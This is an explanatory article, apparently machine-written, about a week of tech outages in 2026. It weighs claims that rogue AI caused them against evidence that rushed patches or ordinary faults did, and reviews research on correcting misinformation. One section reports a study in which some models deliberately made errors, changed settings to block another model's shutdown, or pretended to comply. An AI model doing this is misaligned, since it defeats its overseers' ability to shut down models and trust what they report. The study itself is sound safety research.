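CityNews' *Apple joins a parade of technology hiccups in recent days* (2026) reports that Apple wrote only that "an internal update caused some outages". Apple later ruled out a cyberattack, but it did not say which system it had updated or what went wrong.

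*Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) gives figures that make five failures in six days look more like coincidence. Downdetector received nearly six million American complaints in the week to 16 November, its highest weekly total in a year, but the previous 30 days had included only three major outages, compared with a typical five. People were also paying more attention than usual. Beth Sanner, a former senior intelligence official, said of the NSA's trouble that in other circumstances "this probably would not be reported".

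### Attacks, patches and AI-written code

"AI caused the outages" can mean that an AI attacked the systems. It can also mean that AI tools found so many security flaws that organisations rushed out fixes, which broke things. Or it can mean that an AI wrote or changed the software that failed. Only the first meaning involves a rogue AI, and the evidence for each is different.

Markwayne Mullin, the US secretary of homeland security, blurred these meanings on Fox News on the evening of 16 November. "I believe that it's the SI," he said, short for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. He credited the idea to a contact in the technology industry, whom he would not name but said was not Elon Musk. The contact's theory was about AI-written code, and held that programs that write code and repair themselves could overwhelm systems unable to keep up. In the same interview, Mullin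 said he was 98% certain that there was no cyberattack and called the incidents "all individually unrelated".

The cabinet secretary said he got this opinion from the contact, not from his department's investigators. It still sounds weighty, because a cabinet secretary may have access to secret evidence.

Fortune then published Lichtenberg's article under a headline saying the White House was starting to admit that bank accounts and airline tickets were "under attack from rogue AI". Mullin had said nearly the opposite. The article accurately reports his 98% figure and the companies' explanations, and its title for search engines says only that he "floats AI as the cause".

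Gary Marcus, a prominent AI critic, wrote the next day that Mullin had broken ranks. He told Lichtenberg that he had "the same intuition" as the contact and doubted that the companies were being fully candid. His doubt is reasonable for Chase and Apple, which published little. But none of the three people who share this intuition (Marcus, Mullin and the unnamed contact) claims to have seen a log, so their agreement does not amount to evidence from three witnesses.

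The patching theory has better support. The morning after Mullin's interview, Clayton told CNBC that many organisations were patching old systems and that this sometimes causes failures. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, says in WFTV's *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* that AI finds flaws so fast that companies and agencies feel they must patch them all at once. He adds that the incidents still need investigating.

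Documents show that the pressure was real. ProPublica's *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* describes a recording from May in which a Microsoft manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" to fix the bugs Claude Mythos Preview was finding. In April alone, the model found 231 critical or important bugs in one Microsoft product, SharePoint. Microsoft fixed about 1,400 security flaws in its October update, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Entrepreneur.

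None of this shows that a rushed patch caused a particular outage. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) gives the impression that the organisations had said so themselves. The article relies on a Washington Sun report that banking and NSA sources had told Congress about patches meant to prevent AI attacks, and the person quoted on the patches is an unnamed congressional official. "Admit" is the wrong word because the account reached readers at third hand, and neither Chase's public statement nor the NSA's mentions AI. Tangermann does explain that the theory concerns patches and that nobody had attacked anything, but someone who sees only the headline could easily take it as confirmation of a rogue AI.

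The table applies both theories to each outage, using the evidence published by early December.

| Outage | Best evidence on the cause | "An AI attacked it" | "A rushed repair of an AI-found flaw broke it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Full technical report, supported by leaked memos | Refuted | Unconfirmed; the faulty fix had run since July, and nothing published describes it as a security repair |
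| FAA | Preliminary analysis, and a contractor's statement that agrees on the main point | Refuted, although the final report is still to come | Refuted; the work replaced an old copper line that was due to be discontinued |
| Chase | A short explanation and an FBI official's remark | Unconfirmed and improbable | Unconfirmed; the purpose of the release is not public |
| NSA | A short statement and Clayton's remarks | Unconfirmed and improbable | Partly supported; Clayton confirmed a security patch, but his quoted remarks do not say that an AI found the flaws |
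| Apple | One sentence about an update | Unconfirmed and improbable | Unconfirmed; the purpose of the update is not public |

The patching theory therefore fits the NSA best and the FAA worst. It may also be right about Chase and Apple. It does not explain the whole week, and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said on 17 November that the events were "different in their causation". Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that cascading failures like these are decades old and have nothing to do with AI writing code. She is right that they are old, but nobody outside the organisations knows who or what wrote the software that failed.

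### A failed refutation

A search of the wrong sources can also mislead when it finds nothing. AI Directory (2026), a website that lists AI tools, checked a claim that researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz had found AI models disobeying people to protect "their own kind". It found no mention of such a study in university news and research coverage from early 2026, and suggested that the story might be a rumour.

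Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues did release the study, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, in 2026. They gave models tasks in staged settings where following the instructions would lead to another model being shut down. Some models deliberately made errors, changed settings to prevent the shutdown or pretended to comply, although nobody had asked them to protect the other model.

AI Directory named Wired as its source at the bottom of its page, which was a good lead. A magazine article about a study normally names the researchers, and searching for their names would probably have led to the paper. Searching university news pages had a low *d* because press offices don't announce every paper. The site also rightly advised readers to look for the original paper.

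People had linked this study to the November rumour of an escaped AI. A reader who knew the study was real and saw a fact-check suggesting it wasn't would have reason to distrust the next fact-check.

### Do corrections change what people believe?

A 1994 experiment supports looking for a different cause. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read about a warehouse fire that seemed to have started near carelessly stored paint and gas cylinders. When a later message said that the storage closet had been empty, many readers still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. They did so less often if the correction also gave another cause, such as arson. By this reasoning, saying that a faulty router caused an outage should work better than saying only that an AI did not.

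The fear that a correction will backfire is a poor reason to leave a false claim alone. Many people had this fear for some years, and Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010 that, after reading a correction, some conservatives believed more firmly that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants. They reported in 2019 that no correction had reliably made beliefs less accurate, though a backfire may still happen occasionally.

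It is less clear how long corrections last. Porter and Wood tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain, and reported in 2021 that most of the improvements were still detectable more than two weeks later. John Carey and colleagues tested corrections of false claims about Covid-19 in the United States, Britain and Canada, and reported in 2022 that the corrections worked at first but that most of the benefit had gone by the next survey round.

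Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested a more detailed kind of rebuttal in a 2024 study in *Science*. More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and an AI chatbot then answered those reasons in a short conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Unlike a bare denial, the conversations gave people specific facts about their own arguments.

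All these experiments gave the correction to people who had agreed to take part. Someone who scrolled past a headline about rogue AI on 17 November may never have seen Bedford's testimony two weeks later. Even after the successful conversations, most believers still believed. On a scale from 0 to 100, a person who started at 80 would still have been at 64 after an average reduction.
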